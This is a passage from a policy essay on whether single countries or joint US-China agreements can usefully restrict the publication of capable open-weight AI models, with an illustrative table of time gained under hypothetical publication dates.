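People often argue that no country acting alone can restrict open models, because developers elsewhere will supply them. Events in June 2026 seem to support this. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

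But GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, and Z.ai must have trained it before the order. The Commerce Department also lifted the controls only after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards. The episode shows that foreign alternatives can appear quickly, but not that they forced the department's decision.

How much one country can achieve with export controls or a ban depends on who would otherwise publish first. Suppose a Chinese company is ready to publish a model with a certain dangerous ability in January, an American company in June and a European one the following January.

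| Who blocks publication (invented dates) | When the first open model appears | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | – |
| The United States alone | January | None |
| China alone | June | 5 months |
| Both | The following January | 12 months |

In this example, the two countries gain more by acting together than the sum of their separate gains, because each closes the gap that the other leaves open. The United States gains nothing by acting alone only because the example puts the Chinese company ahead. In reality, American companies have the strongest models but keep them closed, so a rule against publishing them would matter only if one of these companies decided to publish or a less cautious American developer caught up. The rule would then delay the open release of comparable hacking capabilities by roughly four to seven months, which is how long AISI estimated open models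 take to catch up.

A blanket American restriction on open models would be harder to justify. Just Security argues that it probably wouldn't slow China and would lead governments, universities and start-ups around the world to build on Chinese models instead.

The small number of developers makes joint action more realistic. Brookings' examples of companies working on open models include Poolside and Reflection in the United States; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. Even with Alibaba, Meta, Nvidia and a few others added, an agreement on the most capable models might need to cover only about a dozen companies. That number could grow as training gets cheaper, and a developer in a country outside the agreement could still publish its models.

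The Chinese and American governments both have reasons to cooperate, since their banks and hospitals are equally exposed to hackers and pandemics. Uren doubts that Beijing will long tolerate the release of increasingly powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Yet when Xi visited Trump in Washington in September 2026, Hedlin noted that what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention.

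An agreement to withhold certain models would be unusually easy to monitor, because everyone can see when a company publishes one, but a release can't be reversed. The two countries would therefore need to agree on tests that developers must pass before publication, and on who may check the results. Each would have to let outsiders learn something about unreleased models it regards as strategic assets, and this will probably be harder to negotiate than the list of forbidden abilities.
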